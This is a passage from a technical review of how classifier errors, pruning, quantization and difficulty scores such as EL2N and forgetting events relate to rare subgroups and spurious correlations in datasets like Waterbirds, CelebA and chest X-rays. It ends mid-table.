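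The Bayes formula combines the two effects. Its starting odds for the correct label are best for landbirds on land, followed by waterbirds on water, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The early-stopped network's training error rates rise in that order, and so do the fully trained network's test error rates. For the last two groups, however, the training error rates are 37% and 87.5%, while the test error rates are almost equal (26.7% and 27.4%). The early-stopped network therefore seems to follow the group frequencies more closely.

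The groups in CelebA follow the same order, with one exception. Non-blond men should be the easiest group, but their published enrichment is 0.32, compared with 0.01 for non-blond women. A network that associates women with blond hair should misclassify non-blond women more often than non-blond men. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, a method based on a briefly trained network put 28.7% of non-blond women in its "hard" category for non-blond people, and at most 14.9% of non-blond men. The two enrichment values may have been swapped in the published table, though this would not change the figures for blond people.

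Liu and colleagues also studied online comments, where the label was "toxic" or "non-toxic" and the attribute was the demographic group mentioned. All eight groups of toxic comments had an enrichment of about 8.5, and all eight groups of non-toxic comments were below 0.1. The errors were concentrated in toxic comments, the rarer label, and barely depended on which demographic group was mentioned.

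### Predicting the minority's share of errors

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives a formula for how many errors should come from mismatched images. It assumes that the network predicts the label its attribute suggests with probability 1 − ε. If the attribute matches the label in a share ρ of the images, then

minority share of errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

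For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, well above the 46% in Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds count. The formula assumes that the network misclassifies 98% of the mismatched images, but their network misclassified only about 117 of 240, or 49%. It had evidently learned something about the birds by the time they stopped training. The formula also assumes the same error rates for both labels, so it leaves out label imbalance.

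### Swapping the errors for other images

An image can be misclassified because of its group or because of something peculiar to it. To compare the two, Liu and colleagues replaced each Waterbirds error with a random image from the same group and retrained their second network. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they instead removed all waterbirds on water from the error set, it fell to 80.7%. For training the second network, an image's group mattered more than which particular image was used.

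A variant of the test seems to contradict this, but a change in group composition probably explains the result. Liu and colleagues replaced the errors on matched backgrounds with random images on matched backgrounds, ignoring the label, and worst-group accuracy fell significantly. About 136 of the 140 replaced errors were waterbirds, whereas 77% of a random selection would be landbirds.

The swap test is not very informative for waterbirds on land. The network had misclassified 49 of the 56 training images in that group, so any set of 49 images from the group would include at least 42 of the misclassified ones. The test is more informative for waterbirds on water, where there were over a thousand images to choose from.

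It also measures how useful the images are for training another network, not how hard they are. The early-stopped network classified 87% of waterbirds on water correctly, and group membership can't explain why it got those right and the other 13% wrong.

### Finding rare subclasses from errors

These counts require group labels. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) looked for failing groups without such labels. They ran a trained network on held-out images and used CLIP to convert each image to a list of numbers. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on these numbers to separate the images the network got right from those it got wrong. Because CLIP converts text to the same kind of list, they could also find the captions furthest towards the "wrong" side.

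The study used held-out images and CLIP because a network can memorize its training images. If it has memorized the images of the few older women in its training set, its internal features for them may differ greatly from its features for older women it has never seen.

To test the method on rare subclasses, they used CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, each with five equally common subclasses. For example, beavers are a subclass of aquatic mammals. In each superclass, they removed a large fraction of one subclass from the training data, then ranked the five subclass captions by how well they described the failures. The caption for the reduced subclass came first in 80% of the superclasses and in the top two in 95%. Random guessing would give 20% and 40%.

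This is good evidence that errors concentrate on rare subclasses, because the researchers created the rarity themselves rather than using images that were rare because they were strange. However, it was a fairly easy test of discovery, since the method only had to choose among five captions that included the right answer.

Jain and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish old from young faces in a version of CelebA where age was strongly correlated with sex. Their method flagged images as likely errors, and 89% of those images showed older women or younger men, who made up 33% of the data. These groups were therefore overrepresented among the flagged images by a factor of 2.7, close to the maximum possible factor of 3.

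An attribute does not have to be very rare to be associated with errors. Jain and colleagues examined chest X-rays without effusion, or fluid around the lungs. About 38% were taken from front to back, a position often used when patients are too ill to stand. These images accounted for 55% of the network's errors, which works out to an error rate of about 18%, compared with 9% for the other position. The network may have used the position as a sign of illness, but front-to-back images are also usually less clear, so image quality could have contributed.

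### Hidden subclasses in medical images

A diagnosis often covers several conditions that look different. If nobody has labelled them separately, good average performance can hide a subclass that the model classifies poorly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

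One serious example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing a network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the network scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

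Rarity was one of four identified causes, along with inaccurate labels, subtle visual features and spurious correlations. In a hip-fracture dataset, the network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which were 13% of the cases. It missed cervical fractures about 4.7 times as often as fractures overall. Subtrochanteric fractures were even rarer, at 5% of the cases, but had a higher detection rate of 95.7%, although there were only 29 of them.

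A clearer counterexample is a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", in which the more common of two abnormal subclasses was much harder to classify. Metal hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal images, and the AUC for those images was 0.98. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43%, and the AUC was 0.76. Hardware is easy to see, while degenerative disease is subtle, and the original labels had missed 40% of it.

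Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tried to find these subclasses automatically by clustering the network's features and comparing the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 84% of images in the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. For the limb X-rays, the high-error and low-error clusters contained similar proportions of each subclass, so clustering did not separate the subclasses.

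Later work has also found that classifiers do not always fail on the groups people think to check. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a mammogram classifier. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, was associated with a higher risk of false negatives, but race and breast density were not significantly associated with that risk. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the metadata available to developers.

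### How well discovery methods work

Researchers now call a failing group an error slice, which *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines as a coherent subset of the data on which a model consistently underperforms. To find the attribute responsible, the paper compares images with the same label, with and without the attribute. Unlike the raw share of errors, this comparison helps separate the effect of the attribute from that of class imbalance.

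In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several slice discovery methods on datasets with known failing groups. For each known group, they picked from each method's slices the one whose ten most typical images included the most members of that group, and recorded what proportion of the ten were members. On CelebA, the classifier's task was to predict sex.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
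|---|---|---|---|
| Domino (clusters CLIP features and errors) | 53% | 61% | 75% |
| GEORGE (clusters the network's features) | 34% | 55% | 64% |
| HiBug2 (tests combinations of attributes) | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Spotlight (looks for regions of high loss) | 5% | 25% | 7% |
| k-means clustering | 5% | 20% | 12% |
| CB-SLICE | 78–83% | 84–92% | 82–91% |

These scores are optimistic because choosing the best slice for each group requires knowing the groups. They also cover only ten images per slice. On Waterbirds, Domino scored 53% on the ten most typical images, but only 5% of all images in its matched slices belonged to the corresponding failing group.

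CB-SLICE has two advantages over the other methods. It searches only among the errors, where minority images are already over-represented, and its network predicts human-labelled concepts before using them to predict the class. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues supplied 112 labels for parts of the birds, as well as labels for the background. The method therefore had labels for the attribute that defined the groups, although it didn't need information about which groups failed.

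Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024), in *ViG-Bias*, report much higher scores for Domino: 90% on Waterbirds and 87% on CelebA. The choice of validation images may explain the difference on Waterbirds. In the official validation set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so mismatched images are easy to find. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where only 5% are mismatched. Someone who doesn't know the groups can't balance them in advance, so the lower figures are probably more realistic.

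*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses errors more directly. After brief training, its method divides each class into images the network got right ("easy") and images it got wrong ("hard"), then trains the network to predict both the class and the category. The method placed 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men in the hard category of the correct class.

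These figures measure recall, and precision could be much lower. The method placed 74.2% of blond women in the easy category, so up to 25.8% could be in the hard one. At CelebA's training proportions, the hard category for blond people could hold about 1,000 men and as many as 5,900 women, in which case men would be only 15% of the blond people in it.

Most of these results come from a few simple datasets. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks mainly test simplified spurious correlations such as those in Waterbirds and CelebA.

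### When errors do not reveal the minority group

**Label noise** can make minority images a much smaller share of an error set. When an image is mislabelled, a network that recognises it correctly appears to be wrong, and most of these false errors come from the majority. If the predictions of Liu and colleagues' early-stopped network stayed the same, randomly flipping 10% of the Waterbirds training labels would raise its apparent errors from 257 to about 685 and reduce the share that are correctly labelled minority images from 46% to 15%.

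Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, tested how label noise affects methods that rely on a network's errors. One method, SELF, retrains the network's last layer on the misclassified images with the highest losses. With 10% label noise, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8% to 7.6%, far worse than random guessing, presumably because most of the selected images had flipped labels and the network learned the wrong answers. Another error-based method, RAD, fell only from 91.2% to 79.3%, so the damage depends on how a method uses the errors. Stromberg and colleagues could repair most of the labels by taking a vote among each image's nearest neighbours, but they had added the noise at random, and mistakes that people make consistently on similar images would be harder to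 correct this way.

A model that fully fits its training set makes too few errors there to study. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained ResNet50, for example, misclassified at most one of the 1,387 blond men in CelebA's training set. Stopping training early leaves more errors, but the timing matters. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results when they stopped after 40 to 60 passes and worse results when they stopped much earlier or later. They needed group labels on a validation set to find this out. Errors on held-out images can be used instead, but a rare group may have too few errors. A thousand held-out pictures with CelebA's proportions would include only eight or nine blond men.

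Failures are harder to separate when several shortcuts overlap. Jain and colleagues' method finds only the most prominent failure in each class. When Marani and colleagues tested the Domino method on NICO++, a dataset with many contexts, Domino's score dropped to 24%. FACTS first trains a network to rely more heavily on shortcuts, which makes them easier to find. It scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA but 55–61% on NICO++.

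Even in Waterbirds, errors can involve attributes other than the background. Konforti and colleagues' network correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water. In one group of failures, it had also predicted the landbird's size wrongly. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, and essentially all the medium-sized birds on lakes are. A landbird on a lake that the network takes to be medium-sized therefore has two attributes that count against the correct label, and grouping the images only by background would miss the effect of size.

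Some attributes are also hard to detect from a network's features. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how images were acquired. Clustering the features can therefore miss a failing group defined by that variation. Marani and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their method, which uses heatmaps of the regions that influence a prediction. The method can't detect a change that affects the whole image, such as a difference in brightness between scanners.

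Finally, a rare group may be **easy to learn**. In one task from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with only 234 eights among 43,542 training images. Standard training still reached 93.9% accuracy on the worst group. The network learned to classify many of the eights correctly early in training, so its errors were less reliable for identifying the rare group.

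## Pruning and quantization: which images change label

Besides counting errors, researchers can find the images a network recognises only weakly by compressing it, because the weakest predictions should change first.

Pruning sets a large share of a network's weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. The zeroed weights no longer contribute to the output, so the network can run with less memory and computation. Quantization keeps the weights but stores them less precisely, for example as one of 256 values instead of a 32-bit number. This also makes the network smaller and faster, but introduces a small rounding error in each weight.

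### Compression identified exemplars

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They trained 30 networks at each level of compression, because even two networks trained the same way disagree about some images. They pruned gradually during training and quantized after training.

An image is a compression identified exemplar if its most frequent label among the compressed networks differs from its most frequent label among the uncompressed ones:

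CIE(x, t) = 1 if M_t(x) ≠ M₀(x), and 0 otherwise

Here M_t(x) is the label that the 30 networks at compression level t predict most often for image x, and M₀(x) is the label that the uncompressed networks predict most often. The formula does not use the true label or any attribute, so it also works on unlabelled photographs.

The exemplar test is sensitive to close votes. If 16 of the 30 uncompressed networks label a face blond and 14 of the 30 compressed ones do, the face is an exemplar. If the count falls from 30 to 16, it is not, because most of the compressed networks still label it blond. Hooker and colleagues therefore also rank images by adding up the change in the number of votes for each label. The first face scores 4 and the second 28.

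| Compression | Accuracy | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73% | |
| 30% pruned | 94.75% | 555 |
| 50% pruned | 94.81% | 638 |
| 70% pruned | 94.44% | 990 |
| 90% pruned | 94.07% | 3,229 |
| 95% pruned | 93.39% | 5,057 |
| 99% pruned | 90.98% | 8,754 |
| 8-bit quantization (hybrid) | 94.65% | 404 |
| 8-bit quantization (fixed-point) | 94.65% | 414 |

At 95% pruning, accuracy falls by only 1.3 points, but 5,057 images change label. These can't all be test images, because the 45.6% accuracy on them implies about 2,750 errors, and a network pruned this heavily makes only about 1,320 errors on the whole test set. If they came from the training set, they would be about 3% of it. An earlier paper, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019), reports that 16.17% of CelebA images change label at 90% pruning. That figure is probably far too high,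 because it is 3,229 images divided by the size of the test set alone.

Attributes that are rare in the training set were over-represented among the images whose votes shifted most. Some of this may be due to the label, because only 15% of the faces have blond hair. An attribute that often accompanies blond hair could be over-represented even if compression affected only the recognition of blond hair.

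### How many changes are due to compression

Some images would change label even without compression. At 30% pruning, accuracy did not fall, yet 555 images changed label. Comparing two sets of 30 uncompressed networks would show how many of these changed only because the networks' vote was close.

The 2019 paper contains something close to this control for ImageNet. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, but 2,019 of the 50,000 test images changed label. Hooker and colleagues also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the average. With 16-bit weights, the difference was significant at the 5% level for 58 of the 1,000 classes, where chance alone would produce about 50. At 90% pruning, 5,136 images changed label and the difference was significant for 637 classes, so heavy pruning clearly affected some classes more than others.

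The exemplars are also hard to classify, but their low accuracy partly follows from their definition. CelebA's hair-colour task has only two labels, so when the most frequent label changes between the two sets of networks, it must be correct for one set and wrong for the other. This pulls accuracy across the two sets towards 50%, and the measured accuracy was between 45% and 53% at every level except 99% pruning. On ImageNet, where at most one of the two sets' most frequent labels can be correct, accuracy on the exemplars was 39.8%, against 76.8% for all test images.

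The human study in the 2019 paper gives better evidence that these images are difficult. In it, 85 people examined 1,230 ImageNet pictures without knowing which were exemplars.

| Property | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Class closely resembles another | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Blurred or otherwise corrupted | 13.7% | 14.4% |

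These properties make an image difficult or ambiguous even when its attributes are common, so being an exemplar doesn't show that rarity made the image hard.

### Error rates by sex and hair colour

The CelebA results also include error rates for each sex, averaged over ten networks. False positives are non-blond people labelled blond, and missed blonds are blond people labelled non-blond.

| | Uncompressed | 95% pruned | Relative rise | Rise in points |
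|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All errors** | | | | |
| Men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 24.5% | 0.58 |
| Women | 7.15% | 8.92% | 24.7% | 1.77 |
| **False positives** | | | | |
| Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.5% | 0.46 |
| Women | 4.12% | 4.39% | 6.3% | 0.27 |
| **Missed blonds** | | | | |
| Men | 62.65% | 67.92% | 8.4% | 5.27 |
| Women | 19.09% | 26.78% | 40.3% | 7.69 |

Before compression, the networks' error rate on men is a third of their error rate on women, yet they miss 62.7% of blond men and only 19.1% of blond women. The overall rate for men is misleading because nearly 98% of the men in the test set are not blond. A classifier that labelled every man non-blond would have an error rate of 2.33% on men, slightly lower than the networks'.

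Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies existing bias. They emphasise the relative rise in false positives (49.5% for men and 6.3% for women) and link it to the scarcity of blond men in the training set. But false positives among men are errors on non-blond men, who make up 41% of that set. Both increases are also below half a percentage point.

Missed blonds increased more for women by both measures, and the gap between the sexes narrowed slightly, from 43.6 to 41.1 points. However, the uncompressed networks recognised few blond men to begin with, so misses among men had less room to increase. Pruning reduced the number of blond men recognised by 14% and the number of blond women by 10%. Whether pruning amplified the bias against blond men therefore depends on the measure.

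The test set's group sizes show where the additional errors fell. Pruning added about 261 errors per network:

| Group | Share of test set | Additional errors | Share of additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 12.4% | 191 | 73% |
| Non-blond men | 37.7% | 35 | 13% |
| Non-blond women | 48.9% | 26 | 10% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 9 | 4% |

Blond women are over-represented by a factor of 5.9 and blond men by a factor of 4.0. Most of the damage is therefore associated with the rarer label rather than the rare combination of label and attribute. The errors of uncompressed networks have a similar pattern.

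The rise in false positives among men was mostly among older men, whose rate doubled from 1.12% to 2.25%. The rate for young men barely changed (0.81% to 0.86%). Perhaps the pruned networks more often mistake grey hair for blond. The published figures for young and old women can't be correct, because they repeat the figures for all young and all old people, and the two baseline error rates (5.17% and 5.73%) are both below the 7.15% for women overall.

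### Why small groups could lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived an upper bound on how much a group's loss can rise when pruning changes the weights by a vector Δ:

rise in loss for group a ≤ ‖g_a‖ × ‖Δ‖ + ½ λ_a × ‖Δ‖² + smaller terms

Here g_a is the gradient of the group's mean loss, which measures how much its images would still change the weights if training continued. λ_a measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights.

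Small groups tend to have larger average gradients because the total contributions of the majority and minority cancel when training converges, as in the earlier background example. A 5% minority therefore has an average gradient 19 times as large as the 95% majority's. The curvature term is larger for groups close to the decision boundary because it depends on p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

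The argument is weaker for a network that has memorized its training set, because the gradients of all groups are close to zero. The formula is also only an upper bound, so a group with a larger bound does not necessarily have a larger loss.

Tran and colleagues tested the theory on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, using ethnicity as the label. Under heavy pruning, accuracy held steady or rose on images of White people, who made up 42% of the dataset, but fell sharply on the smallest group, "Others", which made up 7%. Since ethnicity was the label, this is evidence about class imbalance rather than rare attributes.

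They also tested a smaller network with ethnicity as the label and age as the attribute. The gap between the best and worst age groups shrank from 17.9 points at 30% pruning to 13.4 points at 90%. Their countermeasure, which retrains the pruned network while pushing all groups towards the same average loss, reduced the gap at 90% pruning to 5 points. But overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

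### Rare diseases

In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained 30 ResNet50s on each of two chest X-ray collections. Average performance first fell significantly at 60–65% pruning, but performance on rarer diseases generally fell earlier and further. The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times as common among the X-rays on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most.

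In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with four pruning methods on chest X-rays and skin images. They suggest that a network learns common diseases through many overlapping features and rare ones through only a few, so pruning is more likely to remove a feature essential for recognizing a rare disease. They did not test this directly.

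Both studies measured performance by average precision, which probably exaggerates the pattern. Average precision measures how well a network ranks images with a disease above the others, and random ranking gives a score about equal to the disease's share of the images. In one of the X-ray test sets, 38% of images are labelled "No Finding" and 0.3% show a calcified aorta. If a network scored 0.70 on the first class and 0.10 on the second, and pruning reduced it to random ranking on both, its score would fall by 46% on the common class and by 97% on the rare one. Random pruning, which quickly ruined performance on every class, also caused larger relative losses for rare classes, as this explanation predicts.

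Some of the affected X-rays may also be inherently difficult. Six radiologists rated 240 X-rays for Holste and colleagues. They rated the X-rays on which the networks disagreed as somewhat harder to diagnose and lower in quality, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### How much pruning it takes

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found that careful pruning of CelebA classifiers added little bias until 90–95% of the weights were removed. Their main networks predicted all 40 CelebA attributes at once. Average accuracy was 90.4% without pruning and 91.1% with 99.5% of the weights removed.

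They measured bias amplification. For an attribute that is more common among women, such as blond hair, this is

(women's share of the people predicted blond) − (women's share of the people who are blond)

Amplification rose slightly between 90% and 95% pruning and more clearly above 95%. Iofinova and colleagues attribute the better results partly to longer training and partly to removing the smallest weights across the whole network, whereas the earlier studies removed the same proportion from each layer. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) also found that the pruning recipe caused most of the uneven damage, though in small networks that detect computer intrusions rather than classify images.

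The studies also use different measures. Hooker and colleagues' error rates imply bias amplification for women of about 1.4 points before pruning and almost zero at 95% pruning. The pruned networks recognise fewer blond men but wrongly label more non-blond men blond, so women's share of the blond predictions is nearly correct. Low bias amplification therefore doesn't show that the networks recognise blond men well.

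Iofinova and colleagues found that as bias rose, predictions became less certain and those for different attributes became more closely related. The share of predictions with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 roughly doubled between the unpruned networks and those with 99.5% of their weights removed. The predictions may have become more closely related because a network with fewer weights has to reuse the same features for several attributes.

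In networks trained to predict a single attribute, bias barely changed with pruning, but it was already about as high as in the most heavily pruned 40-attribute networks. Iofinova and colleagues also created spurious correlations deliberately, for example by adding a yellow square to 95% of the images with blond hair and 5% of the others. The networks relied on the square even without pruning, and pruning made this only slightly worse. This is the most direct test of a spurious correlation in this line of work, and it suggests that most of the problem arises in ordinary training.

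At up to 90% pruning, adjusting each attribute's cut-off so that the network predicted the attribute as often as it occurred in the validation set removed almost all the amplification. This needed no information about sex or age. At 99.5% pruning, correcting the 5% of predictions that were least certain in the unpruned network reduced average amplification by 23%.

### Quantization and backgrounds

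The damage from eight-bit quantization is less uneven than the damage from heavy pruning. On ImageNet, quantization significantly changed the relative accuracy of 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method, compared with 637 at 90% pruning. On CelebA, it produced fewer exemplars than even 30% pruning.

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) quantized CLIP and similar models and tested them on photographs of animals against usual and unusual backgrounds. For each model, they calculated the drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds as a percentage of its accuracy on usual ones. The table shows how many percentage points quantization added to this drop.

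| Quantization method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding after training | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Further training with rounded weights | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotation before rounding, with training | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

With rotation, the changes at 8 and 6 bits were not statistically significant. Bouguerra and colleagues attribute the pattern to rounding errors, which are similar in size for strong and weak signals. These errors can obscure the fine details that identify an animal while leaving a strong background signal intact. Rotation spreads the values more evenly, which allows smaller rounding steps. Their measurements confirm that rounding distorts weaker signals more, but the link to animals and backgrounds is an inference.

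The 4-bit results may overstate the reliance on backgrounds, because the gap is measured relative to accuracy on usual backgrounds. If accuracy is 80% on usual backgrounds and 60% on unusual ones, the gap is 25%. If quantization lowers both accuracies by the same 20 points, the gap grows to 33%.

### Pruning that helps the minority

Pruning can reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut if the weights to be removed are chosen for that purpose. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary trained network, kept its weights unchanged and learned only which channels to switch off. They counted images that broke the spurious correlation more heavily and penalised information about the attribute.

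On CelebA, this removed about two thirds of the weights and raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.5% on a test set in which hair colour and sex were uncorrelated. The method used the predictions of a briefly trained network instead of labels for sex. The original network must therefore have learned useful features of hair colour that its predictions did not fully use. Part of the gain could also come from predicting "blond" more often overall, which average accuracy would not distinguish from better recognition.

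The extra weight on mismatched images seems to matter most. In a test with handwritten digits whose background colour matched the label 99% of the time, accuracy was 88.9% before pruning. Learning which channels to remove raised it to 91.9% without the extra weight and 96.0% with it. Removing the smallest channels never improved on the unpruned network.

Other methods also protect groups during compression. *FairLRF* (2025) reports compressing one layer of a CelebA network while reducing two measures of unequal error rates by 10.6% and 14.9%, without lowering average precision. *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025) describes FairGRAPE as a pruning method that calculates how important each weight is to each group and preserves the balance between groups.

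These methods depend on the network having already learned the core features, and they are less effective at removing several shortcuts at once. De Moura Matos and colleagues also tested digits with two background colours, both correlated with the label. On images where neither colour matched the label, pruning raised accuracy only from 5.2% to 7.7%. Training the pruned network further, again with more weight on mismatched images, raised it to 13.7%.

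## What difficulty scores measure, and why they flag minority images

Ranking images by their response to compression requires dozens of trained networks. Most difficulty scores take less computation because they use quantities that an ordinary training run already produces. Researchers use them to find wrong labels, choose smaller training sets and look for minority groups. These purposes conflict, because one researcher may delete a high-scoring image that another would give extra weight.

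### Four scores and an example

Suppose a researcher saves a two-class network at five checkpoints during training and records the probability it assigns to "waterbird" for the same two waterbird images each time. The probabilities are 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 for a bird on water, and 0.30, 0.60, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for a bird on land.

The simplest score is the mean loss over the checkpoints. Some researchers average the probability of the correct label instead and call the result confidence.

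EL2N, which *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) introduced, is the distance between the network's probabilities and the true label:

EL2N = ‖q − y‖₂ = √( Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ)² )

Here q lists the probability of each class, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Researchers usually calculate EL2N early, after 10 or 20 passes through the data. At the third checkpoint, the bird on land has q = (0.40, 0.60) and y = (1, 0), so its EL2N is √(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.85.

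The forgetting score counts an image's forgetting events, or switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. Gradient variance measures how much the network's sensitivity to each pixel changes during training:

V = (1/P) Σⱼ Varₜ( gⱼ(t) )

P is the number of pixels, and gⱼ(t) is the rate at which the output changes with pixel j at checkpoint t. In a one-pixel example, the gradients at five checkpoints are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 for the bird on water and −0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the bird on land.

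| Score | Bird on water | Bird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| EL2N at the third checkpoint | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient variance (one pixel) | 0.002 | 0.126 |

All four scores rate the bird on land as harder. With two classes, EL2N equals √2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, so it ranks images in the same order as the loss at the same checkpoint. With more classes, EL2N also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong labels. If the correct label gets 0.40, the loss is 0.92 however the other 0.60 is divided, but EL2N is 0.85 when one wrong label gets all of it and 0.63 when nine wrong labels share it equally.

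### Agreement and noise

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared ten scores, including these four. After averaging over runs, every pair of scores had a rank correlation above 0.6. About 85% of the variation lay along a single direction, to which all the scores contributed almost equally. They interpret this direction as a common notion of difficulty.

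Agreement among the scores doesn't show why an image is difficult. A blurred bird, a wrong label and an unusual background can each keep the loss high, which raises most of the scores together. *Anatomy of a failure* warns that a single score may conflate hardness with subgroup membership, which is one of its reasons for averaging six scores. Averaging reduces errors specific to one score, but it can't remove errors that most of them share.

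Scores for individual images are also noisy, because each run starts from different random weights. Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over five runs and compared the resulting ranking with one from another five runs. The median change in rank was 3–10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. When they split the dataset into easy and hard halves, 5–20% of the images moved from one half to the other. Harder images generally varied more from run to run.

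Difficulty scores also depend on the type of network. For most scores, the values for eight well-chosen images were enough to tell a ResNet from a VGG, an older design. A group's average score should be more reliable than any one image's score, because much of the random variation cancels out.

### Why minority images get high scores

Early in training, a strong spurious feature can push the loss on minority images above log 2, which corresponds to an EL2N score above 0.71 in a two-class task. Fazla and Hashemi point out that any score that rises with the loss will then depend mainly on the spurious attribute.

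Forgetting events are a less direct sign. If a network misclassifies an image of a blond man for fifty passes and then memorizes it, the image has zero forgetting events, the same score as the easiest image in the dataset.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested how well several scores rank minority images above the rest. EL2N and uncertainty both did substantially better than random ranking on all five datasets in their main comparison. Uncertainty measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. The average precision of forgetting events was well above that of random ranking on Waterbirds (23.9% versus 4.7%) but only slightly above it on MetaShift (35.9% versus 30.4%).

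Scores that measure an image's distance from the centre of its class or cluster, in the features of a pretrained network, were close to random at flagging minority images on the more realistic datasets. In UrbanCars, for example, distance from the class centre had an average precision of 5.2%, against 5.0% for random ranking. An image can lie far from the centre for many reasons besides a mismatched attribute.

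Even loss-based scores miss some shortcuts. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained networks to predict sex from CelebA faces. In their training set, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. The networks misclassified many women with glasses, yet the training images with glasses were spread evenly from easy to hard. Because most men had no glasses, the networks had to learn other features, so glasses made little difference to how quickly the networks fitted an image.

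### Rare, mislabelled and complex images

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three reasons for a high difficulty score. The image may be mislabelled. It may be rare, meaning that the training set has only a few examples of its type. Or it may be complex, meaning that its type needs a more complicated rule, or more examples, than the rest of the dataset.

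Extra data may do little for complex images. *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* found that on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adding 3,250 easy training images raised accuracy on easy test images from 47% to 80%, while adding 5,000 hard ones raised accuracy on hard test images only from 17% to 24%. But the study defined hard images by a network's mistakes partway through training, so they may include mislabeled images and unusual ones that have little in common. Adding more images like these would probably not help much.

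Maini and colleagues tell the three types apart in two stages. They split the training set at random into halves A and B and train a network on A until it classifies every image in A correctly. They then continue training on B alone and record, for each image in A, the point after which the network always misclassifies it. They call this the second-split forgetting time.

A cat mislabelled as a dog should have a short forgetting time, because B contains many similar cats with the correct label. A rare image should have a longer one, because B contains few similar images that could contradict its label. The network should keep classifying a complex image correctly, because B has more examples of the same kind. Maini and colleagues proved versions of these claims for an overparameterized linear model. That model eventually forgets rare images, but much later than mislabelled ones.

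To test the method, they randomly changed 10% of the labels in several datasets. The table shows how well different scores identified the changed labels, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
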